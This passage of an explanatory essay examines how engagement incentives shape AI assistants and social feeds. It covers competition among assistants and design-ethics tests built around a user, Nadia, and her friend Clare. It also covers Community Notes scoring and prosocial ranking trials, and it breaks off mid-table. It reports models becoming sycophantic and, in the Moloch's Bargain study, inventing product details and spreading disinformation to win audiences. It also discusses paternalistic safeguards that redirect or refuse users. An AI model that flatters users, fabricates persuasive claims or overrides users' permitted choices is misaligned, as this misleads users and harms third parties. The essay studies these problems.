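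OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a by-product of helping users, and rewarding a by-product or a means as if it were the goal is risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a stylised example in which a system earns a large reward for reaching its goal and, by mistake, a small one for an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the system must wait a long time for its next reward, so it does better by staying at the intermediate step forever. OpenAI says it monitors return visits but does not reward them in training. However, its A/B tests also compare patterns of use, so users' habits can still influence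 which model it releases.

Outsiders cannot easily check the promise about answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that clear labels on advertisements are not enough, because users have no access to the training process and cannot tell whether it has biased an answer towards a product. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement made people trust an assistant less, even though they had asked about that product. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to let an assistant personalise its answers.

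OpenAI has promised that advertisers will not change its models' answers. Even if it keeps that promise fully, it could still have an incentive to prefer a model that brings people back more often, because advertising makes each visit worth more to the company.

### The case for competition

A company that neglects its users can lose them to a rival. This threat should be stronger for assistants than for social networks, because people can switch assistants without persuading their friends to switch too. By contrast, many students who used TikTok wished everyone would leave but did not want to leave alone. Reputation also seems to matter. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

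Businesses are probably the most demanding customers. A software firm can run an assistant's code and see whether it works, and it bears much of the loss if the code fails. *The Inference Bottleneck* notes that many firms depend on one supplier because they have built their systems and tools around its models. But it also describes growing use of software that routes requests to different suppliers, which makes switching easier.

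*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that, in theory, a user who consults several competing assistants can do as well as with one perfectly aligned assistant, even when no provider shares the user's goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's own.

For example, suppose one provider earns a commission on phone A, so it values a sale of that phone at its worth to the user plus 10, and values a sale of phone B only at its worth to the user. A rival instead adds 10 to phone B and nothing to phone A. The average of their values for each phone is its worth to the user plus 5, so the biases cancel and the average ranks the phones as the user would.

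However, if both providers earn an extra 10 whenever the user comes back, every average of their goals includes that same 10. Competition can remove biases that differ between companies, but this argument gives no reason to expect it to remove a bias they share. Under every business model in the table above, companies have an interest in return visits and in whatever reward flattery brings.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. If providers can tailor their assistants to each user, and the providers' goals meet a weak condition, competition gives everyone results comparable to those from a perfectly aligned assistant. If each provider must offer everybody the same assistant, the market can settle on assistants that tell users nothing useful. In this model, competition works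 because of personalisation, which many critics associate with manipulation. But the theory measures success by each user's own preferences, so a man who wants to hear that his sister is to blame may be told that she is.

Conlon and Schwardmann found evidence that newer models are no more one-sided than older ones, and that extra flattery did not attract users. This suggests that competition is at least not making models steadily more sycophantic.

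### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also reward whoever is most persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this by training two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products with pitches based on real product descriptions, win votes with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and attract readers with social media posts based on news articles. Another language model played twenty people, who each compared two versions of every text and chose one. The researchers then trained the models on the winning texts. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

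Another model checked the texts for problems before and after training. The table shows the results with text feedback. An untrained model competing with itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Problem checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
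| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. The prompts had told the models to stay truthful. One product description did not mention what a watch case was made of. The original model's advertisement didn't mention the material either, but the trained model's advertisement said it was silicone.

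The paper's abstract makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, trained with a different method. The largest increase it reports, 188.6% more disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama gained readers while its disinformation fell. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40% although its sales hardly changed, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself and not from whatever persuaded customers.

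Real people also found the trained Llama's sales pitches more persuasive, preferring them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But El and Zou tested competition for a first impression, without the reputation and repeat business that are supposed to keep sellers honest. No buyer could discover, for example, that a watch case was not silicone and leave a bad review. The results are most relevant where buyers never learn the truth, or where other people bear the consequences of their mistake. Both may be true when voters believe a false claim about a candidate.

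### When the careful assistant looks worse

In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) uses a village with two genies to ask what happens when users do eventually find out. The first genie, which represents an assistant trained purely on approval, grants every wish in whatever way will earn the most thanks and lets the harm fall on the neighbours. The second, which represents an assistant that audits its own actions, considers the harm first and sometimes changes or refuses the wish. The approval-seeker is a deliberate extreme, since real products combine approval with other aims and safeguards.

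Villagers compare notes and tend to copy whoever seems to be doing better. A villager's chance of switching genies is 50% when the two genies seem equally good, and it rises with the other genie's apparent lead. It follows the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose between answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful assistant is worth 1 less to the person using it, but that people value the harm it spares their neighbours at 4. Its true advantage is 3. At first, however, people overrate the approval-seeker by 3 and underrate the careful assistant by 2. Stories from other users correct these mistakes. If the share of people who have learned the truth equals *X*, the share already using the careful assistant, then

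apparent advantage of the careful assistant = 3 − 5(1 − *X*)

| Share using the careful assistant | Its apparent advantage | If users ignored harm to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | −6 |
| 20% | −1 | −5 |
| 40% | 0 | −4 |
| 60% | 1 | −3 |
| 100% | 3 | −1 |

A village that starts at 20% will probably return to the approval-seeker, although most people would be better off if everyone switched. One that starts at 60% will probably end up with the careful assistant. In the right-hand column, the careful assistant never wins, even with better information, because users are right that the approval-seeker serves them better and the harm falls on other people.

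Even the middle column may be too hopeful about sycophancy. Lewis-Sandy assumes that users can later see that the genie did not deliver what it promised, and that they tell their neighbours. Someone with faulty software will notice, but in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, so they would have had no complaint to pass on. In Lewis-Sandy's model, the village also has a limited stock of some shared resource, such as trust or patience, which may run out before enough people have switched. This is more likely in larger communities.

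The outcome may still be bad if the careful assistant wins. Its audit may weigh harms differently from how the community would, or miss harms that take years to appear. In the model, people switch assistants only by copying someone who uses the other one, so once everyone has the same assistant, nobody can switch, even if it does harm. Real markets have new entrants, which makes switching easier, but each newcomer would have to win its first users while its advantages were still hard to see.

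## What design ethics asks of products that influence people

The market may not reward a careful assistant, so a developer may need another reason to build one. Design ethics, the study of what designers owe the people their products affect, offers several. Its tests mostly give the same result for crude tricks, such as a fake countdown timer on a shopping site, but they give different results for advice.

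Suppose Nadia's friend Clare repeated something Nadia told her in confidence. Nadia describes this to an assistant she has used for months and asks it to confirm that she should cut Clare off. The assistant can validate the decision, question it (for instance, by asking what Clare said when Nadia confronted her) or decline to judge. It has heard only one side, and it can't tell whether this was a single lapse or the latest of many.

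### What designers would accept for themselves

In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed a golden rule for persuasive technology: designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. They supported it with Rawls's idea that people should choose rules as if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who did not know whether they would be the designer or the user would want the persuasion to benefit both.

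Few designers would want to be talked out of a friendship by an adviser that had learned to please and had heard only half the story, so validation seems to fail this test. But the result depends on the designer's tastes, and one who thinks friends should always take your side might happily accept the same treatment. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander recognised this weakness and relied on their other principles to limit it. For example, designers must not misinform people, and they are responsible for any outcome they could reasonably have predicted.

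That last principle is probably the more useful one for assistants. The two defined persuasion as an intentional effort to change attitudes or behaviour, and nobody at the company intends Nadia to lose a friend. But after the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a developer can reasonably predict that an assistant which sides with people in their quarrels will make some of them less willing to make up.

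### Whose goals the product serves

James Williams, a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, argues in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that digital products compete for people's attention when they should support people's intentions. Tristan Harris, who also worked at Google, has campaigned on similar grounds, originally under the slogan "Time Well Spent". Williams thinks a distraction may stop someone doing what they meant to do that evening, and that enough such evenings may keep them from the life they want and eventually weaken their ability to reflect and control themselves.

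In *The Monster and the Bank* (2018), a chapter of the same book, he says his complaint does not depend on proof of manipulation or addiction. He argues that a technology that isn't on the user's side has no place in the user's life, even if the user could resist it. He also refuses to wait for randomised trials, which he compares to asking for proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. With this comparison, he assumes that the technology is hostile, which is what he needs to show. Whether a feed works against a particular person is partly a question of fact, and many participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones.

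Whether validation or questioning helps Nadia depends on what she is trying to do. Validation works against her if she has told the assistant that she loses too many friends over quarrels, while questioning works against her if she has spent two years trying to leave a friendship that makes her miserable. An assistant that remembers their earlier conversations might have that information, but a new one would have to ask her.

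### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think its deeper harm is to autonomy. Nadia can weigh an argument and recognise a threat, but she can't allow for an influence she doesn't know about. Such an influence could wrong her even if it led her to a better decision.

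An agreeable answer might count as manipulation by this standard, because Nadia cannot see that training rewarded agreement and the answer appeals to a common wish to be told we are right. But manipulation in this sense normally involves someone who means to hide the influence, and sycophancy can emerge from training without anyone intending it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, since it is often open. The target of a guilt trip, for example, usually knows what is going on. And if noticing manipulation ended it, the natural remedy would be to train users to be more alert, which puts the burden on the wrong people. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, which means trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons they may have for doing so. On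 this view, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the company chose them just to increase use, but not if it chose them because they remind people why they wanted to meditate.

This definition fits assistants better. A developer that rewards whatever responses please users, whether or not those responses give them reasons, is careless in Klenk's sense even if it never planned to flatter anyone. Asking questions can be careless too, since "What did she do next?" may help Nadia think or may just keep her talking. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a test for hooks that keep users talking, including cliffhangers, promises to be "always here for you" and remarks that make users feel guilty for having been away. The test has a separate clause for users who asked for a chatty companion.

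*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, adds that a developer who makes engagement a design goal has put influence ahead of the user's interest before anyone uses the product. The developer will not see the problem in its own measurements, because influencing users is what it measures as success.

However, Klenk's definition also covers many ordinary sales pitches and much of what parents do with small children, and Klenk does not regard all of this as wrong. A critic who calls an assistant manipulative in this sense therefore still has to explain why the manipulation is wrong.

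### People who never use the product

Clare does not appear in any of these tests, except perhaps as one of Nadia's goals. She would count in value sensitive design, an approach that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s. Its practitioners consider both a product's users and its indirect stakeholders, the people it affects who do not use it. For example, doctors and nurses use a hospital's record system, but patients have at least as much at stake. BJ Fogg, an early researcher on persuasive technology, likewise recommends listing every stakeholder before judging a design, according to UX Magazine's *Towards an Ethics of Persuasion*.

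Putting Clare on the list does not settle how much her interests count. She has no right to Nadia's friendship, and an assistant that pressed Nadia to keep seeing her for Clare's sake would overstep. But Clare has a reasonable complaint if the assistant calls her a bad friend after hearing only from someone who is angry with her. Asking Nadia questions that bring in Clare's side of the story serves Clare best, while declining to judge at least avoids condemning her.

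### Duties like a doctor's or a lawyer's

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest because that person depends on their judgement and cannot easily check it. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" towards their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that the companies' business models conflict with such duties, that nobody could enforce the duties at the companies' scale, and that the label might displace stronger measures.

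Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a narrower claim about assistants that people use over long periods. Their developers control things that matter to users' welfare, users can't inspect how the developers exercise that control, and users come to rely on them. Lange argues that this becomes a fiduciary relationship because the developer, by designing a product that seems attentive and concerned, has in effect promised to act for the user. This includes the relationship with a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal matters. Lange derives four duties, which the table applies to Nadia.

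| Duty | What the developer must do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Keep its own interest in engagement from shaping the product at users' expense | Choosing the version that brings people like Nadia back most often |
| Care | Find out about harms that build up too slowly for users to notice | Never checking whether heavy users become isolated |
| Candour | Tell users what they need to know to protect themselves | Changing how the assistant treats her without telling her |
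| Good faith | Change the product only for purposes that fit what users signed up for | Making it more confrontational because the developer thinks that would be good for her |

A developer can breach a duty of loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client was entitled to a judgement free of that conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, an excellent answer to Nadia does not excuse a developer who shaped the assistant to maximise return visits.

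*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a measure that could create this conflict. The paper's system for evaluating assistants is trained to predict, among other things, whether a user comes back within six hours. If Nadia cuts Clare off at noon and returns to the assistant at three because Clare has sent a furious reply, her return counts as a success. The researchers state that the measure does not track welfare and can't show whether people return because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't.

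Lange would allow developers to learn from signals that track real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are a poorer guide, and relying on them is a failure of care. It becomes a failure of loyalty if the developer knows the ratings mislead but doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement. The developer should eliminate any conflict of interest if possible, or else neutralise it, for instance by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how the assistant behaves. If neither works, the developer must stop the conflicted activity. This is a severe conclusion because Lange doubts that current methods can fully separate engagement from what the developer optimises.

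### Preferences and the ideal of a good assistant

A loyal developer still has to decide what to aim for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that user preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct preferences from their values, sometimes on the spot, and those values may not determine which option is better. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones.

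An assistant could aim for what its user would want if better informed, which helps when the user is mistaken about a fact. If Nadia learned that someone else had leaked the secret, she would presumably change her mind and be glad she had. This approach helps less when her values change. If she comes to value independence more than loyalty, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones.

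Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, as a good teacher does. They point out that the people who compare answers in preference training already apply such standards when they judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless. In their view, a good assistant helps a person facing a truly hard choice make an informed decision, without pretending to know the answer. It also respects other people, and might try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger. So the assistant should help Nadia think without judging the matter for her if she is calm and torn, but question her if she is furious and wants to hurt Clare.

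One proposal is to have everyone with a stake in these systems negotiate the standards. That may be difficult, because people disagree about whether a good confidant takes your side.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specifically that companies keep ordinary preference training for work such as coding, and offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Nadia could choose a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with her, or a coach that challenges her. The mode would separate support from endorsement, so the assistant could acknowledge that a betrayal hurts without agreeing that the friendship should end. The assistant would also look for patterns across conversations. If Clare is the fourth friend Nadia has dropped this year, the assistant's answers may together have harmed Nadia even if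 each was reasonable on its own.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Test | Validate | Question | Decline to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers would accept it themselves | Fails for most designers | Passes | Passes |
| Serves Nadia's own goals | Passes if she has long wanted to leave | Passes if she wants to keep her friends | Seldom much help |
| No hidden influence | Fails if someone meant to hide the pull towards agreement | Passes if the purpose is plain | Passes |
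| No careless influence | Fails if the aim is to please her | Fails if the aim is to keep her talking | Passes if it helps her see her reasons |
| Considers people affected | Fails if it condemns Clare unheard | Passes if it raises Clare's side | Passes in part |
| Loyalty | Depends on the developer's motive | Depends on the developer's motive | Depends on the developer's motive |
| Good assistant | Fails while the facts are unclear | Best if she is acting in anger | Best if the choice is truly hard |
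| Well-being mode | Comforts her but does not endorse the decision | Fits the collaborator and the coach | Fits a collaborator that leaves the choice to her |

Validation does worst, but largely because so little is known about Clare. If Nadia had described years of threats, a plain "yes, you should get away from her" would pass most of these tests, and an invitation to consider Clare's point of view could be dangerous. The tests for loyalty and carelessness judge why the developer made the assistant answer as it does, which nobody can learn from a transcript, so two assistants could give Nadia the same reply even though only one of their developers had wronged her.

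### The objection from paternalism

Nadia is an adult, and choosing her friends is a very private decision. She has known Clare for years, while the assistant has read only a few paragraphs. A developer that builds the assistant to resist her is claiming to know what she wants better than she does. Nobody can check that claim, because a considered preference leaves no record. The developer has to guess, and its guess is likely to reflect its own values or convenience.

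Correctly guessing what is good for users would not give a developer the right to interfere. Lange imagines a developer who decides that people are better off with an assistant that pushes back more. The developer expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. Lange argues that it still wrongs its existing users, because they never agreed to let the developer change something they relied on to fit its own idea of what is good for them. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a similar complaint about safeguards that redirect people from long exchanges with an assistant. If someone explains that these exchanges help them think, the product may treat the explanation as a sign of risk.

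Scale adds to the worry, because a developer who believes that people give up on each other too easily could apply that belief to hundreds of millions of people, while a friend who believes it can influence only a handful. Korinek and Balwit's warning about the altruist who becomes a dictator is relevant even to friendship. Being questioned is also hard on people who have good reason to leave. Someone escaping a controlling friend or partner may have already heard many times that she should think again.

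Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a therapist, a mentor, and a parent who refuses a child sweets. The parent comparison strengthens the critics' case, since no developer has a parent's authority over Nadia. The other two are better, but people usually choose their therapists and mentors, and can find out something about their training and views.

The objection is strongest against an assistant that refuses to help Nadia or steers her covertly, and much weaker against one that asks a single question and then does as she wishes. A developer also cannot avoid influencing her by having the assistant agree. If training has made the assistant more likely to say yes, the developer is already influencing her decision, for reasons that have nothing to do with her friendship.

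Repairing that tilt can bring loyalty and good faith into conflict. A developer that finds its assistant has been flattering people to keep them coming back should fix it out of loyalty, but good faith is supposed to limit changes to a product that some users liked as it was. Anderson and colleagues note that users have complained about assistants that affirmed them too much, and also when an assistant turned cold. Lange recommends documenting the reasons for such a change and, where possible, offering settings that leave the choice with the user.

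### Later approval, user controls and disclosure

People's later approval is a weak defence of guidance, because people get used to what they have done. Defenders of some guidance often appeal to this approval. If Nadia is glad next year that the assistant made her pause, it hardly seems to have overridden her. But suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant urges 100 people in her position to end the friendship and another 100 to repair it, and that 80 in each group are glad a year later. Their approval would support both policies equally. People can still approve even after a serious mistake, as Sharma and colleagues found among Claude users with false beliefs.

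A stricter version would require that the person still approve after learning how the influence worked. Nadia might not mind learning that the assistant questioned her because she had once asked it to, but she would probably mind learning that it agreed with her because agreement brings people back. This version rules out some influences that depend on secrecy, though a developer would still have to predict her reaction before acting.

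Letting users choose the assistant's role removes much of the guesswork about which role they want. People do use such controls. When Allcott and colleagues offered people limits on their phone use, most used them. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let people compare three assistants, most preferred the sycophantic one, so those who would gain most from a coach may never choose it. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels will steer people even when a mode is optional, and they want outsiders to be able to audit those defaults and labels.

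If Nadia can switch from coach to concierge while she is angry, she will lose the coach when she most needs it. A one-day delay before the coach switches off would restrain her much as the phone limits did, through an arrangement she had made herself. The delay would need an exception for emergencies.

Disclosure is the least intrusive response, but general warnings do little. Lange argues that people forget a notice they saw when they signed up, or assume it doesn't apply to their current conversation. Williams pinned a list of cognitive biases beside his desk at Google, hoping to become less prone to them, and reports that it didn't help at all. A remark at the right moment is more promising. An assistant could say "I've only heard your side of this", which is true and specific, and leaves the decision to the user. But if the assistant was trained to please, Nadia could still give too much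 weight to the agreement that followed this caveat.

### Where loyalty runs out

These replies all protect Nadia but do little for Clare. If Nadia were calm, well informed and certain, and asked for help turning their mutual friends against Clare, an assistant loyal only to Nadia would write the most effective messages it could.

Clare may have a loyal assistant of her own. Suppose a successful campaign benefits the person who runs it by 2 and harms the other by 3. Whatever Clare does, Nadia gains 2 by running hers, and the same is true for Clare. If both run campaigns, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. A rule that stopped both campaigns would have served Clare and Nadia better, even though each assistant served its user faithfully.

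Lawyers have the same problem, but the legal system limits it. The other side can usually have a lawyer too, a judge hears both sides, and no lawyer may help a client deceive the court. A private chat has no judge, and Clare may not know it took place.

Fiduciary duties are owed to particular people, and Lange's account deliberately covers only those between developer and user. Under this account, developers may change an assistant to protect third parties if that is their real reason, but the duty to do so must come from elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints against harming others to the well-being mode. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat respect for other people as part of being a good assistant, and they draw on contractualism, the view that rules should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Clare could reasonably reject a rule that let assistants spread lies about her,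 but she could less easily reject one that let them help Nadia write a civil goodbye.

This suggests limiting what an assistant will do for its user instead of having it weigh everyone's welfare equally. An assistant that cared as much about Clare's happiness as Nadia's might advise Nadia to put up with a draining friendship because Clare is lonely, and few people would confide in it. An assistant can still be firmly on Nadia's side while refusing to lie about Clare or condemn her on one person's word.

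Limits of this kind work best when a single answer harms a particular person in an identifiable way. Feeds seldom cause that kind of harm. Even the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated wishes did little to reduce posts attacking the other side. Most such posts break no reasonable rule, and a feed loyal to its users would keep showing them to anyone who still wanted them on reflection. Any harm they do comes from millions of people seeing them, so a duty owed to each user individually would give the company no reason to stop showing them.

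## Changing what feeds and assistants optimise

A company that wants a less hostile feed has to change how it ranks posts. In the Twitter simulation, ranking by what users say they want left attacks on the other side about as common as before. Bridging-based ranking instead favours content approved by people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes its simplest form, in which software sorts people into groups and scores each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. A post with 95% approval in one group and 10% in the other scores 10%, while a post with 60% approval in both scores 60%.

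The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, which selects corrections rather than ranking the feed. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects the notes that everyone sees. Meta, TikTok and Google have since built similar systems.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm while the feature still had that name. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

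predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so the last part raises the prediction when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The system fits the set of numbers that best reproduces all past ratings, and it uses no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. People who tend to rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. A note's quality is the approval that the other three parts can't explain. X normally shows a note only if its quality is at least 0.40.

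In an invented example, 900 left-wing and 100 right-wing volunteers rate two notes. The volunteers are all equally lenient, the general average is 0.40, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| | Partisan note | Broad note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 100% | 90% |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0% | 80% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 89% |
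| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Note's quality | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The partisan note would narrowly win a simple vote, but only the broad note clears the threshold. For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1 for the left and 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0 for the right, so it attributes most of the left's high ratings to a shared viewpoint. Another thousand left-wing raters would hardly change that.

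The real system is stricter, because it penalises large values and penalises quality five times as heavily as viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues chose this so that the model would explain as much as possible by viewpoint before giving a note any credit. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings from people who found the note exactly average. If a note's ratings point to a quality of *r* and it has *k* of them, its score is roughly

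*r* × *k* / (*k* + 9)

If the two camps rated the broad note in equal numbers, it would therefore need 72 ratings to reach 0.40. A note whose ratings indicated a quality of 0.60 would need only 18. This keeps X from publishing a note just because a few enthusiasts rated it highly, but it also delays good notes.

### What notes do to false posts

Notes change how people respond to a post. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw a note the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an A/B test on the platform, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it.

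A test of that kind cannot show how far a post would have spread if nobody had seen the note. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. The researchers compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a note with a weighted average of posts that never did but had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that, posts with notes gained 46% fewer reposts than their matches. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only 12%, because much of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

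| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 39% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. But the figures in the right-hand column would shrink even if late notes were as persuasive as early ones.

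Most notes appear late or not at all. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of the notes people propose, on average 26 hours after the post. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, cites another study that found an average delay of 65.7 hours. Laprevotte also examined some 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the one for quality. A third of them had good enough ratings but too few, and among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

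Delay matters most in a crisis. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes research by the think tank Demos, which found that users saw hardly any notes on the false claims fuelling the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. Coverage had not obviously improved two years later. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims about the midterm elections that it checked on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

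This may be why studies of the whole platform are less encouraging than studies of single posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a team that first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Corrections can work well on the posts they reach but make little difference overall if they reach few posts in time.

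Laprevotte proposes to publish a note as soon as the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. Applied to ten months of X's data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes to the 92,000 that X published. Of the ratings that randomly chosen raters gave the added notes, 86% were favourable, compared with 91% for X's own notes. The median gain in speed was under an hour, so most notes would still appear late even with a better selection rule.

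### Reordering whole feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested the effects of giving the feed itself a different aim. The researchers invited proposals for better rankers, had a panel of experts judge them, and tested three of the entries along with two rankers of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election, 9,386 Americans used Facebook, Reddit and X through a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts to one of these rankers before displaying them. A control group saw the platforms' own order, with the same short loading delay so that participants could not tell from the speed which group they were in.

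| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | Down 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal took a conservative position | Not significant |
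| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, on topics the user followed | Down 0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates showed less hostility, with an overall reduction of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point thermometer. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankers had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, which did not improve even with the ranker that added news.

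This effect is very small, about the largest that the 2020 Facebook trials could have missed, so the two sets of results do not conflict. It is also uncertain. The researchers had ten main outcomes, so even if none had really changed, there was up to a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though those who dropped out did not differ noticeably between groups.

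The trial probably understated the effect a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. Like the earlier trials, this one changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so it could not measure any change in what friends and creators post. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that such a change would add to the benefit.

The ranker closest to Community Notes, Diverse Approval, was one of the three without a significant effect. It used a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would value each post, and scored the post by the lower estimate. The ranker used no ratings from actual party members, and the researchers did not systematically check the estimates against real people's opinions, so the result is only weak evidence of how a feed based on actual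 approval from both sides would perform.

### What the new objectives cost

If a platform's ranker already maximises the time people spend there, any other ranker must reduce that time. People with the new rankers spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 22 seconds) and 0.2 fewer on Reddit. But they spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, and that increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

X was therefore not holding these users' attention as well as it could have. It may have been optimising for something else, such as replies or return visits, or its ranker may not have been very good. X could apparently have made its feed slightly less polarising while increasing use. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X.

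The Facebook figure is more typical of the problem. Twenty-two seconds is much less than the 1.3 minutes a day that Facebook lost when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people's feeds, so promoting good material may reduce use less than removing bad material does. But a company that keeps whichever version of its product holds people longest would still reject the change. The company would bear a small loss while the benefit went mostly to other people, and better ranking software cannot fix that mismatch in incentives.

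People with the new rankers also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covered meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting or harmful content. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and news is often unpleasant. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much as Add News without a significant decline in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. However, the differences between the rankers are small enough that a second trial could easily reorder them.

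### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

An assistant has no list of posts to reorder, so its developer has to describe the desired behaviour and train the assistant towards that description. OpenAI publishes its description as the Model Spec, which it revises every few months. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long description for Claude, called a constitution. The table compares the constitution with the Model Spec as of late 2025.

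| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
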